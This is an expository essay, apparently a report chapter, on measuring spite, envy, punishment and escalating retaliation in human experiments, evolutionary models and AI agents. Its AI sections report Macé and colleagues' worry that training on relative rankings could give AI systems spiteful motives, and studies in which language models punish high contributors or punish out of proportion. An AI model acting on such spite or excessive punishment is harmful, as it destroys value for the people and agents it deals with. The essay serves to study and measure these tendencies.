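Experimenters have used games to study this easy case. In 2001 the economists Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald let participants pay to destroy one another's winnings, some of which came from arbitrary gifts. A majority paid to destroy at least some money. Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh followed in 2009 with the "joy-of-destruction" game, in which two players each decide how much of the other's money to destroy. When random losses hid who was responsible, players destroyed money in almost 40% of decisions.

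Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*, argue that results like these may exaggerate how spiteful people are. In Abbink and Sadrieh's game, destruction cost the destroyer nothing. In most of the experiments, participants could only harm the other person or do nothing. Null results are also less likely to be published. When Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann (2011) ran a version in which participants couldn't pass off their destruction as random losses, only around 10% were destructive.

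Watson and colleagues therefore let participants help as well as harm. Their 346 online participants first earned points in a game against a computer program. Each could then spend up to 10 points to raise or lower an anonymous partner's score by 3 points for each point spent. The partner could not respond and did not actually exist. About 66% of participants helped the partner, 25% did nothing and 8% harmed the partner.

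That 8% was 29 people, some of whom may not have meant to lower their partner's score. Of the 16 who answered a later question about what they had done, only 9 correctly reported lowering it. If the other 7 misunderstood the game, the rate would be about 6%, but they may instead have been embarrassed to admit what they did.

The option to help isn't the only reason the rate was low. Harm cost a third of the damage it did, so only people with a spite weight above 1/3 should have chosen it, compared with 1/5 in case 5. The experimenters also called the other player a "partner" and told most participants how earlier players had supposedly behaved. Participants who heard about spiteful players were less generous than those who heard about altruistic ones, but most still helped.

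In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (Niszczota and Grützner, 2026), one group of people counted emojis in five pictures and earned a bonus of 100 tokens, worth £1, for getting them all right. Some could get the answers from a language model that could read images. A second group of 491 people in the United Kingdom then received 40 tokens each, which they could spend on destroying the first group's bonuses. Each token spent destroyed five, the same price as in case 5, and nobody gained from the destruction.

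The participants made a decision about each of 13 kinds of worker, and the experimenters carried out one of these decisions, chosen at random. On average, participants destroyed about 10% of the bonus of a worker with no access to the model. The table gives the averages for workers with access. In one condition the participants saw how often a worker had used the model, and in the other they saw only the worker's own report of it.

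| Tasks done with the model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use observed | 10% | 14% | 18% | 25% | 30% | 36% |
| Use self-reported | 12% | 15% | 18% | 24% | 28% | 32% |

Workers who reported not using a model lost slightly more than workers whom the deciders could see hadn't used one. Niszczota and Grützner suggest that the deciders didn't believe those reports. They interpret the rise along each row as punishment for money that people hadn't earned by their own effort. If so, only the 10% destroyed when no model was available could be unprovoked, since the rest was a response to something the deciders thought was wrong.

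### Envy, error and boredom

Even the 10% need not come from spite. An envious person dislikes having less than someone else but has no objection to others doing well from behind. *Rational Adversaries and the Maintenance of Fragility* gives a common formula for this, in which utility falls in proportion to the gap when the other person is ahead. If each unit of the gap costs an agent $\alpha$, paying $k$ to destroy $d$ closes the gap by $d - k$. The agent therefore pays if

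$$\alpha > \frac{k}{d-k},$$

which is 1/4 in case 5. It stops once the two are level, while a spiteful agent carries on.

Envy of this kind could explain some of the burning in Niszczota and Grützner's experiment. A decider who compared their 40 tokens with the worker's 100 could spend 15 to leave both with 25. But every worker had the same bonus, so envy of the amount can't explain why deciders destroyed more than three times as much when the worker had relied on the model throughout.

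A fixed spite weight doesn't explain the pattern either. Half of the participants destroyed no more than 20% of the bonus even when the model had done all the work, and many choices fell between destroying none of it and destroying all of it. Participants seem instead to have been reducing the bonus to what they thought the worker deserved.

The distinction between spite and envy also matters for interpreting animal experiments. Watson and colleagues cite as apparent spite an experiment in which capuchin monkeys removed a partner's access to food when the partner had more, regardless of how the partner had got it. This behavior fits envy at least as well. An experimenter could tell the two apart by giving the monkey more food than its partner from the start, because an envious monkey would then have no reason to remove the partner's food.

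Participants may also do harm by mistake. When they can only harm or do nothing, every careless click counts as harm. If a fifth of the participants chose an amount at random and everyone else did nothing, the average destruction would be 10%. In Watson and colleagues' game, careless participants would help about as often as they harmed, so their mistakes would largely cancel out in the average but would still add to the share of participants who did harm.

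Watson and colleagues suggest that boredom may also lead people to choose destruction, because it is new and more appealing than doing nothing. Participants may also try to do what they think the experimenter wants, and a button for destroying money is an obvious hint. In Niszczota and Grützner's experiment, deciders faced the same choice for workers who had used the model zero to five times, which may have led them to think their answers should differ. The results were similar in the first block of decisions alone, so earlier blocks weren't responsible, but deciders saw all six levels of use within each block.

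Better experiments would let participants help, harm, or do something harmless but equally interesting, and would vary the price of harming. People who act out of spite should destroy less as the price rises, while random clicking should stay the same. Existing results show that some people will pay to hurt a stranger, but they don't show that many people will do so without a reason.

### How relative success rewards harm

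Costly harm is hard to explain if an agent's success depends on its own payoff, but easier if success depends on doing better than others.

Suppose several contestants have 10 points each, and each one's chance of reaching the next round equals its share of all the points. One contestant pays 1 to destroy 5 of a rival's points. With four contestants, it now has 9 of the 34 remaining points, so its chance rises from 25% to 26.5%. With ten contestants, it has 9 of 94, and its chance falls from 10% to 9.6%. In general, with $N$ contestants who start level, the harm pays if

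$$\frac{k}{d} < \frac{1}{N-1}.$$

Competition for places therefore has the same effect as a spite weight of $1/(N-1)$. With two contestants, the weight is 1, and each has as much reason to lower its rival's score as to raise its own. With a thousand, a contestant has almost no reason to harm any one rival, because the other 998 share nearly all of the benefit.

Biologists found the same expression and disagreed about what to call the behaviour. By Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours an act if

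$$-C + RB > 0,$$

where $C$ is the actor's cost, $B$ is the effect on the recipient and $R$ measures how genetically similar they are. A spiteful act has a positive $C$ and a negative $B$, so it can spread only if $R$ is negative. Hamilton measured similarity against the whole population, actor included. In a population of $N$, this gives a random victim a relatedness of $-1/(N-1)$, and several later papers concluded that small populations should favour indiscriminate spite.

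When places in the next generation are limited, harming a rival leaves more room for everyone else, including the actor's own offspring. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020), in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*, argue that the older calculation was wrong to count that benefit as an effect on relatives. If it counts as part of the actor's own gain, $C$ is no longer a cost and the harm is selfish. They conclude that true spite requires the actor to pick out victims who are less similar to it than the individuals who benefit.

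Patel and colleagues apply this to animals that hold larger territories than they need. In an earlier model by Nancy Knowlton and Geoffrey Parker, such "super-territories" seemed to be a spiteful way to keep others out. Patel and colleagues get the same territory size from their own version of the model, but show that the owner's offspring benefit because fewer rivals compete with them for space. They suggest that fighting among male fig wasps, which becomes much fiercer when there are few males in a fig, may be another case of extreme selfishness.

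The contestant that burned a point would be selfish by this standard too, because it lost points but improved its chance of a place. West and Gardner (2010), in *Altruism, Spite, and Greenbeards*, likewise describe spite as reducing the actor's relative fitness, which the contestant's choice didn't do. Burning the point is costly harm only if points are the payoff, so a researcher has to say whether the payoff is points or places before calling the contestant hostile.

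The scale of competition also matters in other models. Gardner and West (2004), in *Spite and the scale of competition*, found that earlier models in which spite evolved often implicitly assumed local competition. *Spite versus cheats*, a study of bacteria, measures each strain's growth relative to its competitors. In that study, spite does best when competition is local and the harmful strain is neither rare nor common, because a rare strain does too little damage to benefit from it and a common strain has few competitors left to harm.

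Who meets whom can have a similar effect. If harmful individuals mostly meet harmless ones, they bear the cost of harming others but are rarely harmed themselves. *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks* (Fulker, Forber and colleagues, 2021) shows that costly harm can also emerge when individuals' behaviour and their network of contacts change together.

### Spite from AI training

The training of AI systems could create the same pressures. Macé and colleagues define a spiteful agent as one that, at least under some conditions, wants to frustrate other agents' preferences for its own sake. They worry that a system might acquire this motive because it was useful in training, and then act on it where it no longer brings any reward.

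Selection on relative performance is the simplest route to this kind of harm. Suppose two programs score 10 and 12, and the developer keeps the higher scorer. If the first program gives up 1 point to destroy 5 of its rival's, it wins by 9 to 7. A developer who selected on absolute scores would have no reason to prefer the destructive program. During training, the program acts selfishly, since destroying its rival's points is how it survives. It would be evidence of spite if the program still gave up points to lower others' scores after the developer had stopped ranking it.

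Spite can also work as a commitment. In Chicken, with the payoffs given earlier, swerving alone gives a driver −1 and the other driver 1, while a crash costs both 10. A driver with a spite weight $s$ prefers to crash if

$$-10 + 10s > -1 - s,$$

or $s > 9/11$, about 0.82. A selfish opponent who knows this will swerve. The spiteful driver then gets 1 without a crash, more than the average of −0.1 that two selfish drivers get in the equilibrium where they choose at random. The opponent gets −1. But two drivers with this weight crash into each other. If selfish pairs play the random equilibrium, spiteful drivers outscore selfish ones only while they make up less than about 11% of the population.

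This advantage depends on the opponent recognising the motive. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work in which evolution doesn't favour concern for others' payoffs, whether kind or spiteful, when agents can't observe each other's preferences. So commitment is a more plausible source of spite among programs that can inspect each other than among strangers.

Spite can arise by the other two routes even if it was never useful. A system trained to imitate people may copy those who retaliate even when they gain nothing by it. A system may also generalise badly from its training. For example, if a threat of severe punishment keeps everyone cooperative, the system never has to carry it out, so nothing in training discourages excessive punishment.

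Macé and colleagues suggest removing some of these pressures by selecting on absolute scores, replacing zero-sum games with other tasks that teach the same skills, and filtering spiteful behaviour out of the data systems imitate. They are unsure how much this would achieve. Developers would need to predict which motives training produces early on, and whether they survive in the finished system. A less spiteful system might also receive worse offers from rivals that no longer feared it, though Macé and colleagues expect this to be a small effect because rivals may not notice the change.

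A developer could look for such a motive by offering a trained system the choice in case 5 outside any tournament. The stranger should have done nothing to provoke the system, and the system should already be ahead, which rules out envy. The system should be able to help, harm or do nothing, and the number of points it must give up to harm the stranger should vary. The points have to matter to the system, because an agent that places no value on its points gives up nothing it values by losing them. Niszczota and Grützner could give people real money, but telling a language model to maximise its score may not give it a comparable stake.

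## Whether punishment that enforces cooperation counts as conflict

The fine (case 6), in which someone pays 1 to take 3 from a free-rider, is costly harm by definition, like the burned money (case 5). But the fine may lead the free-rider to start contributing to the common pool, which can leave everyone, including the free-rider, better off than without it. If we count every fine as conflict, we mark agents down even when their fines prevent a larger loss.

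### What a fine has to achieve

Economists study this problem with the public goods game. Four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a shared project. Every token in the project returns 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whoever contributed it. If player $i$ contributes $g_i$, that player earns

$$20 - g_i + 0.4\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3 + g_4).$$

Each token a player contributes costs that player 0.6 and raises the group's total by 0.6, so the game is a social dilemma. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 20 and the group has 80. If everybody contributes everything, each player earns 32 and the group has 128, which is 48 more.

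In the version with punishment, players see what the others contributed and can then assign them punishment points. Each point costs the punisher 1 token and the target 3, so the group loses 4 in total. If the group would otherwise contribute nothing, punishment that brings about full contribution leaves the group better off as long as players assign fewer than 12 points a round.

This comparison overstates the benefit of punishment, because people contribute something even when nobody can fine them. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports experiments with exactly these payoffs in 16 cities. Without punishment, average contributions ranged from 4.9 tokens in the least cooperative city to 11.5 in the most cooperative. Raising the average from 4.9 to 20 gains the group 36 tokens a round, enough to cover the cost of 9 punishment points, while raising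 it from 11.5 to 20 covers only about 5. A punishment point is worth its cost only if it raises total contributions, now or later, by at least 4/0.6, or about 6.7 tokens.

### Threats that nobody has to carry out

A fine costs nothing if the threat alone is enough to deter free-riding. A player who keeps all 20 tokens while the others contribute theirs gains 12. Four punishment points would cancel that gain, so a believable threat of five makes free-riding unprofitable. If all four players believe the threat, they all contribute, nobody pays a fine and the group earns the full 128.

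The folk theorem, a result about repeated games, makes this idea general. Roughly, if a game has no fixed end and the players care enough about the future, any feasible payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold it down to can arise in an equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma (case 2), for example, each player could cooperate until the other defects, and then defect forever. Defecting gains a player 2 once and loses it 2 in every later round. If the chance of another round is always $\delta$, the threat works when

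$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\delta} \geq 2,$$

or $\delta \geq 1/2$. On the equilibrium path, meaning the play that results when everybody follows the strategy, both players get 3 in every round and the threat costs them nothing.

Once somebody has defected, carrying out the threat is wasteful, because both players get 1 a round when they could still get 3. Both would prefer to forgive and start again, and if they expect to do so, the threat no longer deters anyone. In the simplest version of the idea, game theorists call an equilibrium renegotiation-proof if the players never reach a point where all of them would rather switch to another part of the same plan.

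A different punishment avoids the problem. The defector has to cooperate for one round while the victim defects. The victim gets 5 and has no reason to waive the penalty, and the defector accepts it because refusing only postpones it. Defecting gains 2 in one round and loses 3 in the next, so the penalty deters defection when $\delta$ is at least 2/3. The penalty isn't costly harm, because the punisher profits from it. It isn't an avoidable welfare loss either, because the outcome of 5 and 0 is on the Pareto frontier. Agents that can arrange penalties like this one can therefore enforce cooperation without conflict under either definition.

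Punishment points are harder to justify because the punisher has to pay for them. In a game with a known last round, a selfish player won't pay to fine anyone in that round because there is nothing left to gain. Everyone can work this out, so the threat is empty in the last round, and the same reasoning then applies to each earlier round in turn. Selfish players should therefore contribute nothing, whether or not they can punish.

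### People who punish free-riders

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested this prediction with 112 students, who played ten rounds with punishment and ten without. Some played in groups that stayed together and others in groups that changed every round. The fines differed from those above. Each punishment point took 10% of the target's earnings for the round, and the total cost to the punisher rose from 1 token for one point to 30 for ten.

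| Average contribution out of 20 | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Fixed groups, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

The further someone's contribution fell below the others' average, the more punishment points they received. In the fixed groups, 89% of fines on people who had held something back led to a higher contribution in the next round.

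The effect on earnings was less impressive. In the first round, groups earned about 40% less with punishment than without it. The fixed groups earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20% more in the last round. The changing groups didn't earn more with it until the ninth round, and earned only about 10% more in the last, so punishment almost certainly reduced their total earnings over the ten rounds.

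Punishing brought no obvious benefit to members of a changing group. Sigmund (2007) describes a related experiment by the same economists, with six rounds with punishment and six without, in which participants knew they would never meet anyone twice. Contributions still rose to almost 100% with punishment. Anyone who turned a free-rider into a contributor was helping only that person's future partners. Researchers call this altruistic punishment, because the punisher gives something up for no material return. It is altruistic only towards third parties, since it leaves the target worse off at the time.

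A longer game gives the punisher's group more time to benefit. Suppose a group uses 20 punishment points in its first few rounds, which destroys 80 tokens. If every member then contributes 10 tokens more than they would have without punishment, the group gains 24 tokens a round and recovers its loss in the fourth round after that. If each member contributes only 2 tokens more, recovery takes 17 rounds, which is longer than most of these experiments last.

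Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton compared games of 10 and 50 rounds. According to *The benefits of punishment* (2008), a press release from the University of Nottingham, their groups had three members, each token returned 0.5 to each member, and a fine again cost 1 and took 3. The option to punish reduced earnings moderately over 10 rounds but increased them greatly over 50. In *Threat of Punishment Works, Study Suggests*, Bryner quotes Gächter's explanation that punishment in the long games worked as a threat that people rarely had to carry out. The groups in the long games came close to the equilibrium path described above. However, Discover's *Why punishment is worth it in the end* reports a massive drop in average earnings in the fiftieth round, when people could punish with impunity.

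Anna Dreber, Martin Nowak and colleagues reached a result less favourable to punishment in a 2008 experiment, which Yong (2008) covered in *Winners don't punish*. The blog Grits for Breakfast (2009) said that the ability to punish escalated conflicts and left groups with smaller rewards than groups that avoided punishment. Dreber and colleagues made the milder claim that punishment raised cooperation but not average earnings, and that the people who earned the most tended not to punish. This is compatible with the Nottingham result if the experiment ended before the gains from the fines could exceed their cost.

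### Punishing people who contribute

In the cases discussed so far, people mostly fined free-riders. Herrmann and colleagues found that people in some places also punish those who contribute at least as much as they do, which the researchers call antisocial punishment. The 1,120 participants, university students from similar backgrounds, played in groups of four that stayed together for ten rounds. Students in some cities, including Boston and Melbourne, did very little antisocial punishment, but in others, such as Muscat and Athens, they fined high contributors about as harshly as free-riders. Punishment of free-riders varied much less from city to city.

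With punishment available, average contributions ranged from 29% of the endowment (5.8 tokens) in the least cooperative city to 90% (18 tokens) in the most cooperative. Even compared with the lowest average that any city had without punishment, 4.9 tokens, an average of 5.8 earns the whole group only about 2 more tokens a round, and a single punishment point destroys twice that. An average of 18 earns the group nearly 16 more tokens a round than the highest average without punishment, a gain that almost four punishment points a round would cancel.

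Across the 16 cities, free-riders also tended to raise their contributions less for each point they were fined where antisocial punishment was more common (correlation −0.87). One explanation is that a free-rider has little reason to contribute more if contributors get fined too.

Revenge accounts for some of this behaviour. People who were punished more in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, though the effect was clear in only about half of the cities. Fehr and Gächter, whose students also occasionally fined high contributors, list other possible reasons. A participant may want to earn more than the others, or may contribute everything and regard even above-average contributions as too low. Mistakes can also look like punishment, as they can look like spite in the money-burning games.

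### Refusing an unfair offer

Rejection in the ultimatum game is a borderline case of punishment. A responder who turns down 3 dollars out of 10 gives up 3 and costs the proposer 7. Compared with accepting, this is costly harm, and it is also a bargaining failure that leaves both players below the Pareto frontier. Fehr and Gächter (1998) interpret evidence from this and similar games as showing that even anonymous players are willing to pay to punish hostile acts. A proposer who knows that the responder will refuse anything below 4 does best to offer 4, and then nothing is lost. A refusal, like a fine, carries out a threat that would have cost nothing if the other side had taken it seriously.

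But the responder takes nothing that the proposer already owned. If we measure harm against a default of no deal, as Richens and colleagues' formula allows, a refusal does no harm, but if the default is acceptance, it does harm worth 7. Few people would call it an attack when a homeowner refuses an insulting offer, even though the buyer loses a bargain.

A responder may also refuse out of spite or envy rather than to punish. Spite is enough if its weight is above 3/7, and envy is enough if each dollar of the gap is worse for the responder than losing 3/4 of a dollar. A researcher could test for these motives by letting a random draw choose the split. A responder who refuses in order to punish greed should then accept the 3 dollars, while a spiteful or envious one should still refuse. The researcher could also let the proposer keep the 7 dollars whatever the responder does. Anyone who still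 refuses isn't doing it to hurt the proposer.

A refusal by itself is therefore weak evidence of hostility. It would be stronger evidence if the same responder also paid to destroy money the proposer already had.

### How language models punish

In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had language models play the four-player game with Herrmann and colleagues' payoffs. The models all came from the Qwen 2.5 family and ranged in size from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Punishment raised last-round contributions by about 12 tokens in the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens in the models.

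Teo also found that the models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters punished larger contributors more, by 0.4 to 0.6 for each extra token contributed. The 3-billion model showed no clear pattern, and the largest model punished low contributors instead. Revenge doesn't explain this antisocial punishment, because the punishment a model received in one round barely correlated with the punishment it gave in the next. Teo suggests that these models single out the most conspicuous contributor from the start. This fits the 1.5- and 14-billion models, but the 7-billion model was harsher on low contributors in the first round.

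Teo treats the targeting results as provisional because they changed with the size of the model and the wording of the instructions. When the software couldn't read a model's answer, it also counted it as no punishment. Teo argues that this hardly affects the targeting results, but that is true only if unreadable answers were equally common whatever the other players had contributed. The models were small and are now old, so newer systems may behave differently.

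Even when contributions rise, the group may not benefit. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, Madmoun and Lahlou (2025) had four different models play ten rounds of a public goods game with punishment. When each contributed token returned 1.6 to the group, as above, letting the models send each other one-word messages raised contributions from 48% to 71% but cut average earnings from 184.4 to 127.5 tokens. Madmoun and Lahlou say that models which signalled a willingness to cooperate became targets for exploitation and punishment. When each contributed token returned 4, messages raised both contributions and earnings.

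Language models also punish on behalf of others. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents, run on four language models, with 1,159 adults. Each observer had 10 points and saw one player divide 30 points with another. The observer could give up a set number of points, from 0 to 9 depending on the trial, to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The models punished more often than people did. Their punishment rate jumped when the split went from 15–15 to 16–14 and changed little as splits became more unequal. The number of points required generally affected the models less than it affected people, though the two reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were closer to people in this respect. Asking for a rating of emotions before the decision made both people and models more likely to punish.

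Taking all 16 points from someone who kept one point more than an equal share is plainly excessive. But the observers had no milder option, so the experiment could not show whether a model would have taken, for example, 2 points for a 16–14 split and 10 for a 20–10 split. The results are good evidence that the models give little weight to the losses caused by enforcing equality, but weaker evidence that they prefer harsh penalties to mild ones.

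### Where to draw the line

In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, a call for research proposals, the Cooperative AI Foundation gives punitiveness as an example of a tendency that can enhance cooperation or promote conflict, depending on context. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* uses "punitiveness" more narrowly, for a tendency to impose disproportionately large punishments on wrongdoers. Taylor wants researchers to distinguish it from desirable behaviour such as norm enforcement and deterrence, but doesn't say how.

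One option is to classify punishment by its target, so that punishing free-riders counts as enforcement and punishing contributors counts as conflict. Herrmann and colleagues compare the target's contribution with the punisher's own, which is easy to apply but can give odd results. If one player gives 5, another gives 8 and everyone else gives 20, the first player is punishing antisocially by fining the second, although the second was also free-riding. Classifying by target also assumes that the norm being enforced is acceptable. By the folk theorem, threats can sustain bad arrangements as well as good ones. A cartel that fines a member for cutting its price (case 7) is punishing a rule-breaker, but its rules harm customers. Observers may also disagree about the norm. MIT's *Learning from punishment* describes a model in which observers judge both the punished act and the punisher's legitimacy,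 so that one punishment can strengthen opposing views in different groups.

Proportion is a more useful test when we know how much punishment is needed to deter free-riding. In the worked example, a player gains 12 by keeping everything, so a fine of five points is enough. A fine of thirty points, the most that three other players could assign at ten each, is excessive. But if the players notice only half of all free-riding, the fine has to exceed eight points to deter a selfish player, so a large fine may be a sensible response to poor information.

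Excessive threats do no harm if nobody ever carries them out, but mistakes make it likely that some will be carried out. Suppose the players wrongly take one contribution in fifty for free-riding. With four players, fines of five points then destroy an average of 1.6 tokens a round, and fines of thirty points destroy 9.6. If selfish players already expect to be caught, the larger threat deters them no better than the smaller one.

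An enforcer should also stop once the target complies. This test distinguishes a fine that ends when the free-rider starts contributing from the strategy of defecting forever after another player defects once. The permanent threat may deter just as well, but once someone triggers it, it keeps destroying value with no prospect of a return to cooperation. The test doesn't help in games played only once, since the target has no later chance to comply.

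We could instead ask whether punishment leaves the group better off over the whole game. This test is the closest to the Pareto definition, and it explains why some fines are worth having. But it assesses a whole system of punishment more than an individual act. The same fine can fail in a game of 10 rounds and pass in one of 50, and a fine in the last round always fails, even though expecting it may have kept people contributing. The result also depends on whether the other players respond to fines, which the punisher doesn't control. As with A's gamble on B's costs, it is fairer to judge the punisher by what it had reason to expect.

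The table applies these four tests to some examples.

| Punishment | Target broke the norm | Proportionate | Stops on compliance | Group gains overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five points for keeping all 20 tokens, until the player contributes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the player then contributes 20 for two more rounds |
| Defecting forever after one defection | Yes | No, if a shorter penalty would deter | No | Only if nobody triggers it |
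| Fining the highest contributor | No | No | No | No |
| Taking all 16 points from someone who kept 16 of 30 | Yes, if the norm is an equal split | No | Unknown in a single encounter | No |
| A cartel fining a member that cut its price | Yes, by the cartel's rules | Possibly | Possibly | Members may gain, but customers lose |

Motive is the remaining candidate. Taylor defines vengefulness as spite towards agents that a system believes have wronged or harmed it, and Macé and colleagues also count it among spiteful preferences. Someone who punishes only to deter should stop when there is nobody left to deter. By this standard, much of the punishment in Fehr and Gächter's experiments looks vengeful, because it continued in the last round and among strangers. In a separate questionnaire, people imagined meeting a free-rider after contributing heavily themselves, and their median anger rating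 was 6 on a 7-point scale.

Anger may make the threat of punishment believable, as Fehr and Gächter argue, and angry punishers raised contributions where selfish players would have been expected to fail. It would be strange to call their fines conflict while approving of identical fines from someone who had calculated the benefits. Motive matters more for predicting what an agent will do elsewhere than for deciding whether its fines are conflict. To test for motive, a researcher could let the agent pay to impose a fine that nobody else, including the target, will ever learn about. Such a fine can't deter anybody, so an agent that still pays for it wants the free-rider to lose money.

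An agent that never punishes isn't necessarily a good model for others. The Cooperative AI Foundation warns against confusing cooperativeness with pure altruism, since others can exploit an agent that always cooperates. Taylor asks whether training a system to resist exploitation makes it more punitive. If researchers counted every fine as evidence that an agent is prone to conflict, they would give the best score to the agent that is easiest to exploit.

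It seems better to record every fine as costly harm and use the pattern of fines to judge whether the agent is enforcing cooperation. A researcher could pair the agent with three programmed partners: one that always contributes, one that free-rides until it is fined, and one that always free-rides. An agent that enforces cooperation should not fine the first, and should stop fining the second once it contributes. A few fines are a reasonable way to test whether the third will respond, but an agent that still pays to fine it after twenty rounds, when nobody else is watching, is no longer enforcing cooperation.

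## Conflict as escalating retaliation

A free-rider who is fined may fine the punisher in return, and the punisher may respond with another fine. Each step can look like a reasonable response to the one before, but together they may do far more damage than the free-riding did. We could therefore define conflict by the whole exchange instead of by one act or the final outcome. On this definition, conflict is punitive escalation, a sequence of retaliation in which each response is at least as harmful as the act that provoked it.

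### The retaliation multiplier

Suppose each side answers harm with $k$ times the harm it received. After a first injury of $h$, the replies do harm of $kh$, $k^2h$, $k^3h$ and so on. If $k$ is below 1, the total harm approaches

$$h + kh + k^2h + \dots = \frac{h}{1-k}.$$

If $k$ is 1 or more, the total grows without limit, though in practice it stops growing when one side runs out of means to retaliate. The table starts from an injury of 10.

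| $k$ | First injury | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Reply 4 | Reply 5 | Total so far | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 19.7 | 20 |
| 1.1 | 10 | 11 | 12.1 | 13.3 | 14.6 | 16.1 | 77.2 | No limit |

Two sides may have different multipliers, and the exchange dies out if the product of the two is below 1. Suppose B returns 1.6 times the harm it receives and A returns half. If A starts by inflicting 10 units of harm, the replies are 16, 8, 12.8, 6.4 and so on, and the total harm approaches 130. This isn't punitive escalation, because A's replies are milder than the acts they answer. But with a partner that returned exactly the harm it received, B's feud would never end. A researcher comparing agents should therefore measure each agent's own replies, not the length of its feuds.

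An agent can also escalate while trying to be fair. If it overestimates the harm it receives by 10% and returns what it thinks it received, its multiplier is 1.1. If it also underestimates the harm it does by 10%, its multiplier is 1.1/0.9, or about 1.22. Two agents with these biases would have to aim to return no more than about 82% of the harm they think they received to keep the exchange from growing.

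Even exactly proportionate retaliation is risky when agents make mistakes. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma (case 2), two programs that copy each other's last move will cooperate until one defects by accident. They then take turns exploiting each other indefinitely, and each gets an average payoff of 2.5 a round instead of 3. If each program forgave one defection in ten, the accident would lead to an average of ten defections, including the original one.

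### Pressing harder than intended

People can misjudge force in this way even when nobody is angry. In *Two Eyes for an Eye*, Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) had six pairs of participants take turns pressing on each other's fingers. A machine began each exchange by pressing on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of 25 grams. The experimenters told each participant to return the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions. The force rose by an average of 38% a turn.

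To find out why, Shergill and colleagues asked twelve other people to reproduce a force that a machine applied to one of their fingers. Participants consistently pressed too hard when they pressed on the finger with their other hand, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the machine. The researchers suggest that the brain predicts the effects of the body's own movements and discounts them, so a force feels about half as strong to the person producing it.

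The joystick result also limits what we can conclude about other kinds of conflict. Someone who launches a missile or sends a command to a computer doesn't feel the blow as their own touch. Governments and programs may misjudge harm for other reasons, but this experiment doesn't measure how badly.

### Richardson's arms race

In the 1930s the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson modelled arms races as a continuous version of this process. If $x$ and $y$ are two countries' levels of armament, they change over time according to

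$$\frac{dx}{dt} = ay - mx + g, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = bx - ny + f.$$

Here $a$ and $b$ measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, $m$ and $n$ measure how far the burden of its own arms restrains it, and $g$ and $f$ represent lasting grievances. The arms levels settle down only if

$$mn > ab.$$

If the second country adds one unit of arms and keeps it, the first eventually adds $a/m$ units in response. If the first adds one and keeps it, the second eventually adds $b/n$. The product of these two ratios has to be below 1, which is the same condition as before.

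Suppose $m$ and $n$ are both 2 and the grievances are both 10. If $a$ and $b$ are 1, each country settles at 10 units of arms. If they are 1.8, each settles at 50, and if they are 2.1, the arms race never stops. The grievances are the same in all three cases, so a country's level of arms is a poor guide to the size of its grievance.

Richardson's variables measure weapons, not injuries, so the countries in his model can arm without limit and never hurt each other. The spending counts as conflict in contest theory, but under a definition based on retaliation it counts only if the arms themselves do harm. The equations also leave out deliberate choice. Richardson said they describe what people would do if they did not stop to think.

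### Feuds in the laboratory

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) let participants retaliate against those who had fined them. They retaliated against about a quarter of all fines. Contributors became less willing to fine free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that had no way to punish.

If each retaliation did as much harm as the fine it answered, a rate of one in four would give an average multiplier of 0.25. A fine of 3 would then lead to total harm of only 4. To bring the average up to 1, each retaliation would have to do four times as much harm as the fine it answered. Long feuds are therefore unlikely to explain the whole loss, and much of it probably came from free-riding that people were afraid to punish. However, a few pairs may have always retaliated despite the low average. The experiment also made lasting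 feuds difficult, because participants couldn't identify one another from round to round.

*Counter-Punishment, Communication, and Cooperation among Partners* (Andrighetto, Brandts and colleagues, 2016) reviews later experiments that removed some of these restrictions. In one, Nikiforakis and Dirk Engelmann let participants continue punishing each other for as many stages as they liked in each of ten rounds. Feuds were rare because people used strategies that avoided them. When players kept the same identification numbers throughout, so that a grudge could carry over from one round to the next, they became much less willing to fine free-riders, and cooperation declined. In a 30-round version, the researchers found no evidence that punishment raised earnings.

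This is a problem for the definition because a researcher who counted feuds would find little conflict in these groups, even though the prospect of a feud kept people from enforcing cooperation.

Andrighetto and colleagues found a more encouraging result in an experiment with 192 students in fixed groups of four. Although participants could identify and retaliate against one another, they contributed no less than participants in earlier experiments without counter-punishment. Contributions and earnings were higher when participants could say how much others ought to contribute, or had to send a message whenever they retaliated. This may be because a fine that comes with a reason looks less like a personal attack.

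People also retaliate for reasons other than revenge. In an experiment by Laurent Denant-Boemont and colleagues, which the same review describes, some people used the extra stage to punish those who had failed to fine free-riders. Nicklisch and Wolff (2010) found that bystanders also favoured retaliation against harsh punishment, so some retaliation may enforce a norm against excessive fines.

Laboratory results may understate how far retaliation can go, because experimenters often fix how much harm participants can do. *Does Aggression Deter or Invite Reciprocal Behavior* points out that people outside the laboratory can arm themselves. In many accounts of homicide, a verbal argument turns deadly when one person goes to get a weapon.

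### Escalation scores in simulated crises

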